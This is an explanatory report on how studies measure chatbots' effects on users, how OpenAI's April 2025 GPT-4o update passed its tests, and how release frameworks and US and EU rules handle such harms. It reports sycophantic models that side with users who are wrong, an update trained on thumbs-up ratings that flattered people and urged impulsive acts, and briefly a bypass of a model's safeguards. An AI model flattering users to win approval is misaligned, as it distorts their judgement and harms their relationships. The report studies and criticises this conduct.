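The best-known finding is that people who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is a correlation, because Fang and colleagues didn't control how long people talked. They did account for how lonely each person was at the start, but someone who went through a break-up in the second week might both become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all helped or harmed people.

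Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) controlled the chatbot's behaviour more precisely in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They found a pattern in the internal activity of an open-weight model, Llama 3.1, that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user. They made five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm, by adding or subtracting this pattern at different strengths. In Britain, 2,028 adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

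In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference had fallen to 4 points. Even so, people using the warmer versions grew more attached. Over the month, they reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and the gap widened. They also relied on the chatbot slightly more for advice and became more interested in having an AI companion in future.

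Kirk and colleagues classed 23 percent of the daily users as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that giving people a warm version instead of a cold one would add one such user for every 23 people, or one for every 11 if the conversations were also about emotional subjects. The label describes a trend in a user's ratings and is not a diagnosis of addiction.

Using the warmer versions for a month did not improve people's emotional or social health. The estimated difference in emotional health between the warm and cold versions was zero, with an interval of 0.05 standard deviations either side. A standard deviation measures how much people normally differ from one another, so this null result rules out all but tiny average effects over four weeks. It is far more informative than the laboratory trial's null result because every participant had a score on the health questionnaires,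 while only nine people finished the laboratory tasks.

Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and the warmest put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was a little less warm than the version with the strongest effects, and that models were getting warmer each year. Their participants came from the general population, so the averages could hide serious harm to a small number of vulnerable people.

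### Trials of flattery

People like to hear that they are right, and many chatbots tell them so. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models told users that their actions were justified. On average, the models did so 49 percent more often than people did. In one test, the models took the writer's side in 51 percent of posts from an online forum where readers had agreed that the writer was wrong.

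They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. After eight exchanges, the people whose chatbot had endorsed them were about 1 point more certain that they were right, on a 7-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again.

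Telling people that the advice came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not significantly change its effect on their judgement. A "written by AI" label would therefore be a weak defence against the advice's influence.

These trials had no neutral chatbot, so Cheng and colleagues can't separate the effect of agreeing with people from the effect of criticising them. The critical chatbot may have caused part of the gap in willingness to apologise by persuading people that they were wrong, which could be an improvement over talking to nobody.

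Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues added a neutral chatbot and a longer trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). They assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. The researchers chose situations in which agreeing with the user could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effects may be larger than in everyday use.

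By the end of the study, users of the flattering chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, and were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice. Their satisfaction with real social contact averaged 5.51 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.70 for the neutral chatbot's users, a small difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. They spent no less time with other people.

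### From single users to society

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides evaluation into three levels: the model, the person and society. Evaluation at the model level includes benchmarks and close reading of the model's answers. At the person level it covers values, bias and safety, and at the societal level it extends beyond the individual user.

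A test of a model for flattery counts how often it sides with the user, while a trial with people measures whether users become less willing to apologise. At the level of society, we would also want to know how other people are affected, but these trials did not include people such as the friend who never gets an apology. Ziems and colleagues call such people indirect stakeholders, and give the example of patients whose doctor takes notes with an AI system.

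Effects that look negligible in a trial can also be important across a large population. Suppose that 10 percent of people are seriously dissatisfied with their social lives, and that a chatbot lowers everyone's satisfaction by a fifth of a standard deviation. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, the share rises to about 14 percent, or about 4 million more people among 100 million users. The calculation assumes that the effect lasts and is the same for everyone, and a three-week trial can't establish either.

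In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) propose a shared system for observing how people use AI. Their Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, plans to recruit large online panels to do realistic tasks with commercial systems. Participants would report when they corrected the AI, worked around it or gave up, and FRAME would log their steps. Automated scripts would run the same tasks. A "metrics hub" would turn the results into regular indicators, such as how much rework a tool causes and whether some groups have to work harder to get a good answer.

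If the scripted runs succeed 90 percent of the time and the panel succeeds 60 percent, an employer who had seen only the benchmark score would learn from the gap that the tool needs better instructions or more supervision. FRAME could also find problems that nobody had thought to design an experiment for.

The panels would still work through scenarios that someone else wrote, which differs from watching people in their own jobs and homes. FRAME's reports would also be mainly descriptive. If heavy users were less skilled, Schwartz and Waters would face the same difficulty as Fang and colleagues in working out whether the heavy use or the lower skill came first. It would make sense to use the panels to notice a pattern and a randomised trial to find its cause. FRAME was still building its system when the proposal appeared, so its usefulness is not yet known.

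### A model people prefer that leaves them worse off

The hardest case for any of these methods is a model that people like in a short trial but that harms them over several months. The flattering chatbot may be an example. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people briefly try all three versions without labels, 54.6 percent chose to continue with the flattering one, so a developer who ran only this test would release it. The people who chose it mostly did so because they found it easy to talk to and felt it understood them, and they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

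Continued use is also poor evidence that a chatbot is good for people. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people became more attached to a warm chatbot even as they enjoyed it less. A company that measured success by how many users came back could mistake that attachment for satisfaction.

A trial would have to measure people's lives outside the chat and run long enough for the harm to appear. Suppose a chatbot lowers well-being by 0.05 standard deviations each month. After one month, researchers would need about 6,300 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. After six months, the effect would be 0.3 standard deviations, and they would need only about 175 per group. For harms that grow steadily, running a trial longer can be much more efficient than recruiting more people.

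Keeping participants in a long trial is difficult. Nearly 16 percent of the chatbot users in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial failed to complete all 12 sessions. If a six-month trial lost that share of its remaining participants every three weeks, fewer than a quarter would be left at the end, so it would have to start with about 770 people per group. Dropout could also make the chatbot look safer than it was if people who felt worse were more likely to quit, so researchers would need to keep surveying people who had stopped using it.

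Testers would also have to decide in advance what counts as being worse off. If a harmless chatbot is tested on 20 unrelated outcomes, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will show a significant difference by luck. Ibrahim and colleagues included social satisfaction in their plan, but only as an exploratory measure. The flattering chatbot did not make people's mood worse than the other versions did. Their trial is therefore a reason to run a longer one with social satisfaction as a main outcome, but it does not prove that flattery leaves people worse off overall.

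Some people would object that adults can judge for themselves whether a comforting chatbot is worth a slight loss of satisfaction with their friends. It may well be worth it for someone who has no friends to talk to. The objection is weaker if using the chatbot changes what people want. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a warm chatbot increased people's interest in AI companions, while a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. A long trial could test this by moving half of the flattering chatbot's users to the neutral version for the final month, then asking everyone which they would rather keep. If most of those who had used both chose the neutral version, people's preference for the flattering one in the short trial would be a poor reason to give it to them.

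## Release frameworks that require evidence from people

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, after a small test in which users seemed to like the new version. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after it began releasing it.

### How a flattering update passed its tests

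The company described its checks in detail in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers about suicide and health | Did not block the release |
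| A/B test on a small share of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the model seemed helpful and respectful | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |

No test in the release process measured flattery. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for a while, and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the process. The expert testers didn't name flattery as the problem either, and some were more worried about a change in tone. OpenAI had to weigh a vague unease against good numbers, and it relied on the numbers, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

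The A/B test was a particularly poor check on this update. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It then used the same kind of rating as part of the test, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well.

OpenAI had also tested parts of the update separately, including changes to how the model used feedback and memory, and each had looked beneficial. The company's early assessment was that these changes may have caused the flattery in combination, so testing them separately was not enough.

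Fortune (2025) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who pointed out that the company's published principles for its models have a section against flattery. That section did little good without a release test of whether the model followed it.

OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let volunteers try some updates early. It also said that it would block releases over problems such as deception or personality, even if the only evidence was its testers' judgement. A few days earlier, in a shorter account called *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

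These changes are sensible, but they mostly concern the model's answers and what users say about them. None commits OpenAI to finding out whether an update leaves people lonelier or more dependent after several months. OpenAI reports that it has since worked with mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to psychosis, self-harm and emotional reliance, and that it has set up an expert council on well-being (*An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026). Expert advice can improve the answers, but it doesn't measure how they affect people.

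### Releasing a model in steps

OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update within days because the model ran on the company's servers. In 2019, it released GPT-2, a text generator that anyone could download. It could not recall copies from other people's computers, so it published four versions over nine months, starting with the smallest.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains why OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse. Between releases, its staff watched online forums for signs of misuse and gave four research institutions early access. One of them, Cornell University, provided an early example of evidence from people informing a release. It studied how susceptible people were to disinformation written by the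 model, and found that making the model larger brought diminishing gains in how convincing the text was.

At each stage OpenAI decided whether its experience with a smaller model justified releasing a larger one. It found some discussion of misuse but hardly any attempts at it, and published the full model in November 2019. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that forum posts reveal little about governments or organised criminals. The delay could also hold back access to such models only for a limited time, because students elsewhere had already built similar ones.

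OpenAI chose its own research partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed giving that choice to a neutral "staged release board". It argues that a board would produce a wider range of tests, and that auditors would worry less about losing access if they reported unflattering results.

For chatbots, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, set out eight matters for researchers to settle before release:

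- what the model is for, and what else people might do with it
- who will use it
- what good and harm it might do
- what tests show about those effects
- what outside experts and affected communities think
- what rules will limit harmful use
- what users will learn about the model
- how users can report problems, and how their reports will change the model

They apply the list to two invented cases. Researchers who publish a model for download can restrict its licence or approve requests one at a time, but can't control how many people end up with it. Researchers who put a small demonstration online can admit only adults, stop after a fixed number of users and close it if something goes wrong.

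Dinan and colleagues had already described something close to flattery, the "yea-sayer effect", in which a chatbot tends to agree with harmful statements. They also noted that the usual measures of chatbot quality, such as how engaging people find it, do not cover its effects on the world. But their list lets researchers set their own standard of evidence, so a team could answer all eight questions with careful guesses. The list is also not meant to block useful research except in extreme circumstances.

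Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, asks developers to choose among six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's servers, available to other software through an interface, downloadable, and fully open. More openness lets more outsiders study a system but makes misuse harder to control. A staged plan can also fail. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on its own servers, and somebody leaked the model 12 days later.

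Solaiman observes that serious research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years, but that developers of powerful systems can't wait for long-term evidence. Both points seem right, and together they favour a limited release during which research continues, instead of a single decision based on the evidence available at launch.

In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) add that making a model available doesn't determine who can use it. People could download Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, but running it on their own machines required at least $200,000 of chips, which most couldn't afford. By contrast, a chat window lets people with no technical skill use a model whose inner workings are secret. Solaiman and colleagues want developers to consider the cost, ease and usefulness of access, and how many people will have it. For interaction harms, releasing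 a free app that remembers its users may therefore matter more than publishing the model.

### What frontier safety frameworks treat as dangerous

The largest developers now publish frontier safety frameworks. A developer typically names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold, tests new models against it, and promises stronger safeguards or a delay if a model reaches it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the dangers that twelve companies' policies covered as of December 2025.

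| Danger | Policies that cover it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 |
| Cyberattack or malware | 11 |
| Automated AI research, autonomy or loss of control | 8 |
| Manipulation or persuasion | 2 |
| Unlawful discrimination | 2 |
| Emotional dependence or loss of skills | 0 |

Even fewer policies than this have a trigger for harm in ordinary use. By METR's count, only nine of the twelve set capability thresholds. Those nine don't include the policies of Cohere and NVIDIA, the two companies that list discrimination. Google DeepMind's is the only policy that both lists manipulation and sets thresholds.

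Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation would not have covered the GPT-4o case. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies the threshold to models that can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with harm "at severe scale". It classes this as misuse, meaning that somebody deliberately uses the model to do harm. A chatbot can flatter people because they enjoy it without anyone intending harm. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory.

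The framework's rules on retesting would also miss such an update, because an update can make a model far more flattering without making it any more capable. Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before its first outside release, but it reassesses a later version only if the model has gained significant capability and the gain could undermine the earlier case for safety.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is dated 15 April 2025, nine days before the company began releasing the flattering update. The three areas it tracks are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, so the company could have followed it perfectly and still released the update.

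These documents reasonably concentrate on catastrophe, and Google DeepMind says that its other practices deal with other risks. But developers have published few comparable rules for those other risks, with a stated threshold and consequence. OpenAI admitted that it reviewed general behaviour less formally than the dangers it tracked. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused ‘Head of Preparedness’* (2025) reports that by December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive was mentioning effects on mental health while advertising for a new head of preparedness, but a job advertisement does not set a threshold for those effects.

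Companies can base a trigger on evidence from people. Google DeepMind (2026) describes manipulation tests in which researchers randomly assigned participants to a model told to steer them, a model without that explicit instruction, or material that involved no AI. The researchers measured participants' behaviour and recorded their attitudes before and after the test. A company that wanted a threshold for flattery or dependence could use the same design.

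### Proposals for evidence before release

In *Adaptive Trust Infrastructures for AI*, Hill proposes a public system called AI ClinicalTrials.gov. Organisations would register each new AI product or major update and assess its psychological, ethical and social effects before release. High-risk systems would have to meet set standards of safety and trust. Hill suggests pilots, simulations and long-term studies, and says they needn't cost as much or take as long as medical trials.

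Hill's proposal is a one-page abstract, and Hill has not tested the design. The abstract doesn't specify the standards, who would set them, or what makes an update "major". The name is also a little misleading, because the real ClinicalTrials.gov is a register of studies, and a separate agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether a drug can go on sale. Hill would combine the two jobs. The register alone would be much easier to set up and still useful, because a company that had announced its main outcome in advance couldn't quietly switch to a more flattering one.

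*Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026) makes a narrower proposal, for systems that people treat as companions. Developers would carry out a *relational impact assessment*, reporting whether the system remembers its users, keeps a consistent personality, mirrors emotions or presents itself as human, and whether its users include children or isolated people. The answers would determine which of four tiers the system belongs to.

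| Tier | Kind of use | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A tool | Ordinary product safety |
| 1 | A tool that adapts to its user | Disclose what it learns, and let users control it |
| 2 | An emotional relationship | Limit designs that maximise attachment, and monitor dependence |
| 3 | A deep bond | Clinical oversight, and a transition plan before any change of personality |

Pasandi and Pasandi's sample assessment puts the companion app Replika in the top tier, based on its design and earlier research. The assessment is cheap because it doesn't need a new trial, but they predict attachment from a list of features instead of measuring it. They acknowledge that no validated instrument yet exists for assigning the tiers, and that the boundary between the second and third rows is unclear. Their wider argument concerns whether AI systems deserve moral consideration, but a regulator could use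 the assessment without taking a view on that.

Other proposals require different amounts of evidence for different uses. *The Evidence Ladder* (2025) describes five levels: the developer's own tests, tests on past data, an independent audit, a monitored field trial, and certification with continuing review. A film recommender might need only the first or second. A tool that screens job applicants would need an audit and a field trial. In the paper's example, two business units try such a tool for six months, and the employer pauses it if the selection rate for any group falls below a threshold for two weeks running.

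Companion chatbots are hard to place on this ladder, which concerns systems that judge people. Someone who has become dependent on a chatbot may find it hard to leave, so the stakes may be higher and the effects harder to reverse than the ability to close the app at any time suggests. The developer should probably judge reversibility after people have used the chatbot for months.

*The Open-Box Fallacy* adds that permission should cover a particular use, not a model in general, and should depend on six conditions: a defined scope, independent checks, monitoring, a responsible organisation, a way for people to appeal, and agreed grounds for withdrawal. Failing any one condition blocks the release, so a strong audit can't make up for a lack of agreed grounds for withdrawal. The paper doesn't report a trial of its scheme either.

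### A release plan for an invented chatbot

Suppose a company runs a companion chatbot called Wren, with two million adult users. An update would make Wren warmer and let it bring up personal details from earlier conversations. These features put the update in one of the upper tiers of a relational impact assessment, so the company decides to test it on people.

| Step | What the company does | What it needs to know |
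|---|---|---|
| Registration | Publishes its question, measure and limit | What would count as too much harm? |
| Small trial | Compares both versions among 2,000 volunteers for six weeks | Does the update make the average user more dependent? |
| Limited release | Gives the update to 100,000 users for three months | Does it cause rare, serious harm? |
| Follow-up | Keeps some users on the old version for six more months | Do slower effects appear? |

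The registered question is whether users of the new version become more emotionally dependent on Wren than users of the current one. The company names its questionnaire and sets the largest increase it will accept at 0.2 standard deviations. That limit is a value judgement, which is a good reason to announce it before anyone knows the result.

In the small trial, the company randomly gives each version to 1,000 people. It will proceed only if the whole 95 percent interval for the increase in dependence lies below 0.2. Suppose the estimated increase is 0.08, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.17, so the update passes. With only 100 people per group, the same estimate would have had an interval from about −0.20 to 0.36, and the update would have failed.

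The limited release is meant to detect harms too rare to show up in the small trial. Suppose each month one user in 2,000 has a conversation that clinicians judge to be a crisis. Over six weeks, each group in the small trial would have fewer than one such conversation on average. The limited release gives the update to 100,000 randomly chosen users and keeps another 100,000 on the current version, so the company would expect about 50 crises a month in each group.

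Under the stopping rule, the company pauses the update if the update's users have at least 30 more crises in a month than the comparison group. If the update were harmless, chance alone would produce such a gap in fewer than 2 months out of 1,000. If the update doubled the rate of crises, the rule would pause it in the first month about 95 percent of the time, but if it raised the rate by half, only about a third of the time. A lower limit would catch more harmful updates but also pause more harmless ones, so the company has to decide in advance how much of each error to accept.

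A second stopping rule would address concerns like those of OpenAI's testers. Any tester who thinks the update feels wrong could say so in writing, and the company would have to design a test for the concern and run it before the next step. The concern would not block the release by itself, but the company could not dismiss it just because an A/B result was good.

Withdrawing the update could itself hurt people. Replika changed its chatbots' behaviour in February 2023, and Pasandi and Pasandi cite a Harvard Business School study that found the change had harmed users' mental health. People who have spent three months with a warmer Wren may feel a similar loss. Before the release, the company should plan how to withdraw the update, including advance notice, a gradual change where that is safe, and a person to contact. It should also ask users for consent before comparing versions on them,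 and let them refuse without losing the service.

After the full release, the company keeps 20,000 volunteers on the old version for another six months, surveys both groups and publishes the results. It also looks for kinds of reply that predicted dependence in the trial, so that automated tests can count them in later updates.

This plan might have stopped the GPT-4o update, but an automated test could have done so much faster, because flattery is visible in a model's answers. Trials with people are worth running mainly when the harm can't be seen in the answers.

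### Four objections

**Updates can arrive faster than trials finish.** OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, or one every ten weeks. Wren's plan takes about five months to reach full release, so at OpenAI's pace two more updates would be ready by then.

The steps for successive updates can overlap, and a finding about one kind of change, such as added warmth, can apply to several updates. The company could also exempt small changes, but it would need a reliable way to identify them and shouldn't rely on its own expectations. OpenAI expected its April update to be "fairly subtle", and concluded afterwards that there is no such thing as a small launch.

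Google DeepMind's method for assessing dangerous capabilities is a better example to follow. The company runs light tests on later versions of a model and repeats the full assessment when the model has changed enough. A developer could do the same for behaviour by running automated tests of flattery, warmth and persuasion on every complete update, and starting a trial with people when the scores fall outside a registered range. This approach would miss any harmful change that the automated tests don't measure, so occasional trials of apparently minor updates would still be useful.

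**A general-purpose system has no single use to test.** *The Open-Box Fallacy* argues that an organisation that uses a model for a particular purpose should provide the evidence for that use. The paper describes a field experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to get one complex task right. A single decision to approve or ban the model would have been wrong for some of these tasks.

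The reply works well for a hospital or an employer that adds a model to its own service. It works less well for ChatGPT, which one company offers as a single product for almost everything. A company can't register a trial of a use it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI says it had not focused on people using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that had grown a lot within a year.

Developers can still sample real conversations, with proper privacy protection, and choose the uses that are most common or most dangerous. They would have to repeat this as people's habits change. They also shouldn't ignore uses that involve only a small share of people. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and 1 percent of them would be more than 9 million people.

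**Some harms appear only at scale.** Solaiman accepts that tests before release may not detect a system's effects, and that harm after release can be hard to trace to one system. Wren's limited release finds crises that a small trial would miss, but it compares individuals in the same society, so it would miss a change that spreads to everybody. If friends generally asked each other for advice less often, for example, the comparison group would change too.

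A company could release an update in some cities before others and compare whole communities. That requires many cities and a long time, and because people in different places talk online, the update could also affect communities that don't have it yet. For some social effects, it may be impossible to get good evidence before a wide release. In those cases, the most a developer can do is expand slowly, agree in advance what to monitor, and keep the ability to withdraw the release, which it gives up if it publishes the model for download.

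People miss out on an update's benefits while it is delayed. If an improved Wren handled crises better, people would keep getting worse responses from the old version during five months of testing. A sensible plan would therefore let urgent safety fixes go out first and require the evidence afterwards.

For ordinary updates, the value of waiting depends heavily on how quickly people would notice a mistake. Suppose a good update is worth $10 million a month to users, but one update in twenty does no good and costs them $100 million a month until the company withdraws it. Delaying every update for a one-month trial costs users an average of $9.5 million per update. If people would notice the harm within four days of release, a trial that catches every bad update saves an average of only about $0.7 million per update. If they would take six months to notice, it saves $30 million. With these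 numbers, the trial saves more than it costs when a harm would otherwise go unnoticed for more than about two months.

Trials before release are therefore most valuable for slow harms that users don't complain about, although a one-month trial could easily miss those too. For obvious faults, quick tests and a quick withdrawal are usually enough. The calculation also assumes that the company's and its users' losses are reversible, but restoring the old model doesn't bring back the relationship of a person who left a partner on a chatbot's advice.

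Testing also costs money, and the expense would be hardest on small developers. *The Evidence Ladder* suggests shared templates and test collections. These would help with audits, but each developer would still have to pay for its own trial.

### How far the comparison with drug trials goes

A new drug normally goes through a small safety study, then larger studies of dose and benefit, and its maker keeps watching for side effects after approval. The plan for Wren borrows the most useful parts of this system. The developer has to provide the evidence, more people receive the product as the evidence improves, and the rules for stopping are set before the results come in.

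The comparison is weaker in other respects. A drug's composition stays the same after approval, while a chatbot may change several times a year. Regulators approve a drug for a stated condition and often require a doctor to prescribe it. Nobody performs that role for a chatbot's users. Drug researchers can also use a placebo to hide who is getting the drug. Wren's trial can hide which version of the chatbot a person has, but not whether they are talking to a chatbot.

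Outcomes are also harder to measure for AI than for drugs. Doctors largely agree on how to measure blood pressure or survival, but researchers are still developing ways to measure dependence on a chatbot. Drug trials are meant mainly to protect the people who take the drug, not to find out whether someone could use it to attack others, which is the main worry in frontier safety frameworks.

A hosted AI model is easier to recall than a drug. A company can replace the model for all its users within about a day, as OpenAI did, while a drug recall has to reach pharmacies and patients' homes. It is therefore reasonable to require less evidence before releasing a hosted chatbot than before selling a drug, provided that someone monitors its effects closely after release.

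Medical regulation gives little assurance that anyone will study a product after its release. *The Open-Box Fallacy* cites a review of 692 AI medical devices approved by the FDA, which found that the documents for only 62 (9.0 percent) included a forward-looking study after release. Devices face different rules from drugs, but these are the closer comparison because they are software. Wren's maker would also be tempted to neglect the follow-up, since by then the update has reached nearly everyone and bad news can only cost it money. A permission that expired unless the company published its results would give it a reason to finish the study.

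## How law, funding and compute rules could change the rewards

A voluntary release framework does not change a company's incentives. Wren's maker would spend five months and pay for two trials to find out whether a warmer chatbot harms people. A competitor could copy the warmth within weeks and read the published results for free. Careful companies will keep losing out this way unless somebody makes careless releases more expensive, makes careful research cheaper, or reduces the advantage of being first.

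Lawmakers, courts and funders are attempting all of these, mostly with catastrophes in mind.

| Lever | Reward it changes | Evidence it would produce |
|---|---|---|
| European law | Access to the market depends on assessing serious risks | Mostly about dangerous capabilities, with some room for manipulation and mental health |
| American testing before release | Poor test results can delay a launch | Dangerous capabilities only |
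| Lawsuits over harm to users | Harm costs the company money | About people, but only after the harm |
| Grants, prizes and shared facilities | Researchers can afford work that companies avoid | About people, if funders ask for it |
| Minimum safety shares of computing power | Safety teams stop competing with product launches for chips | Almost entirely about models |
| Slower development | Being first is worth less | None directly, but trials could finish in time |

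### European duties on general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. All of them must document their models and summarise their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, including serious harm to a person's health. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk.

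Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined €600 million. The power to keep a model off the market is probably the stronger deterrent, because it can take away the revenue that makes a quick launch attractive.

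A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The code describes manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. Only two of the twelve company policies that METR reviewed list manipulation, so the code adds a risk that most of them omit. A chatbot that flatters people because they enjoy it may still fall outside the definition, since nobody is targeting them.

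Signatories to the code must also consider other systemic risks, such as those to public mental health. The code accepts uplift studies as a method of evaluation, alongside question sets and simulated attacks. But a company in a hurry will choose the cheapest method that the Commission accepts, and a question set costs much less than a trial. The Commission could prevent this by refusing any assessment of manipulation that doesn't measure effects on people. Google DeepMind has already run such randomised trials, so large developers could hardly call this requirement impractical.

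The Act separately bans AI systems that use deceptive or manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Whether a chatbot breaks this ban depends partly on how it affects people, so a regulator would need evidence from people to enforce it.

### Government testing in the United States

In May 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the US Commerce Department, announced that a group from several agencies would test leading models before release. The tests cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to hand over versions with few or no safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024.

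Companies take part voluntarily, but the government has shown that it can stop a release anyway. On 12 June it issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, explains that the government acted on a report from another company, not on a systematic evaluation. The company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier tests. The government later lifted the restrictions without saying what had changed. The Center for American Progress, another think tank, calls the arrangement "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime", set up without authority from Congress.

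Testing before release makes speed less rewarding, because a company with poor evidence may have to wait. This applies only to the dangers that the testers look for. Preparing for these tests gives a company good reason to hire virologists and network security experts, but no new reason to find out whether its chatbot makes people dependent on it.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX now have deadlines under the accord they signed with the White House in September. They agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, and the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The accord is not binding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A company that hires its own auditor can also choose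 one that is unlikely to challenge it.

### The cases for and against approval before release

Sexton argues that vetting should be mandatory because a company can leave a voluntary scheme whenever it likes, which nobody would accept for cars, medicines or nuclear power. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that evaluates models, has a budget of $15 million. Sexton considers this too small for systematic work and wants to raise it to at least $100 million. Sexton also points out that the present system can already block a model, and that a law would base that decision on evidence instead of phone calls.

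Either CAISI or private auditors licensed by the government could do the vetting. CAISI could use classified information more easily, but it might be slow, and a president could interfere with its decisions. Private auditors would be less exposed to political pressure, but the laboratories would pay them, and Sexton warns that they could become "rubber stamps".

Even opponents of heavy regulation are troubled by the secrecy of the present tests. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) responds to a report that the government would not publish its updated rules. Outsiders wouldn't know which companies the rules cover, what the criteria are or how any model did, so they could suspect favouritism when the government clears a model or a grudge when it blocks one. Londoño accepts that officials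 must hide details that would help an attacker, but sees no reason to hide the criteria.

Publishing the criteria would answer most of this objection, and Sexton wants that too. If developers knew the exact test questions, they could train their models to pass, so a sensible rule would keep the questions private but make public what the testers measure and what result is too dangerous. The case for secrecy is much weaker for tests of harm to users, because the results of a trial on emotional dependence, for example, would not help anyone build a weapon.

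Londoño also worries that the scheme could become as prescriptive as licensing, and publication alone wouldn't prevent that. The commentary in *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* adds that compulsory tests would slow American developers compared with foreign ones, and could help large companies obstruct open-source rivals. On the first point, Sexton would reply that the rules must cover any laboratory that releases a frontier model in the United States. That works for a foreign company with American customers and an office to fine, but badly for a foreign model that anyone can download.

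### Three bills in Congress

Several proposals in Congress would turn voluntary testing into a legal duty. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious as they stood on 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

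| Bill | Who tests models | What is distinctive | Named sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verifiers | No binding federal safety standards | Lori Trahan, Democrat |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Advanced models need approval before release | Adam Schiff, Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards, liability and possible limits on capability growth | Two Democrats and a Republican |

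Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act only on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act would also bring civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Most of its measures would not start for 18 months. In the scenario Gan uses to model a race between laboratories, AI advances from automating coding to outperforming the best human experts in the same length of time.

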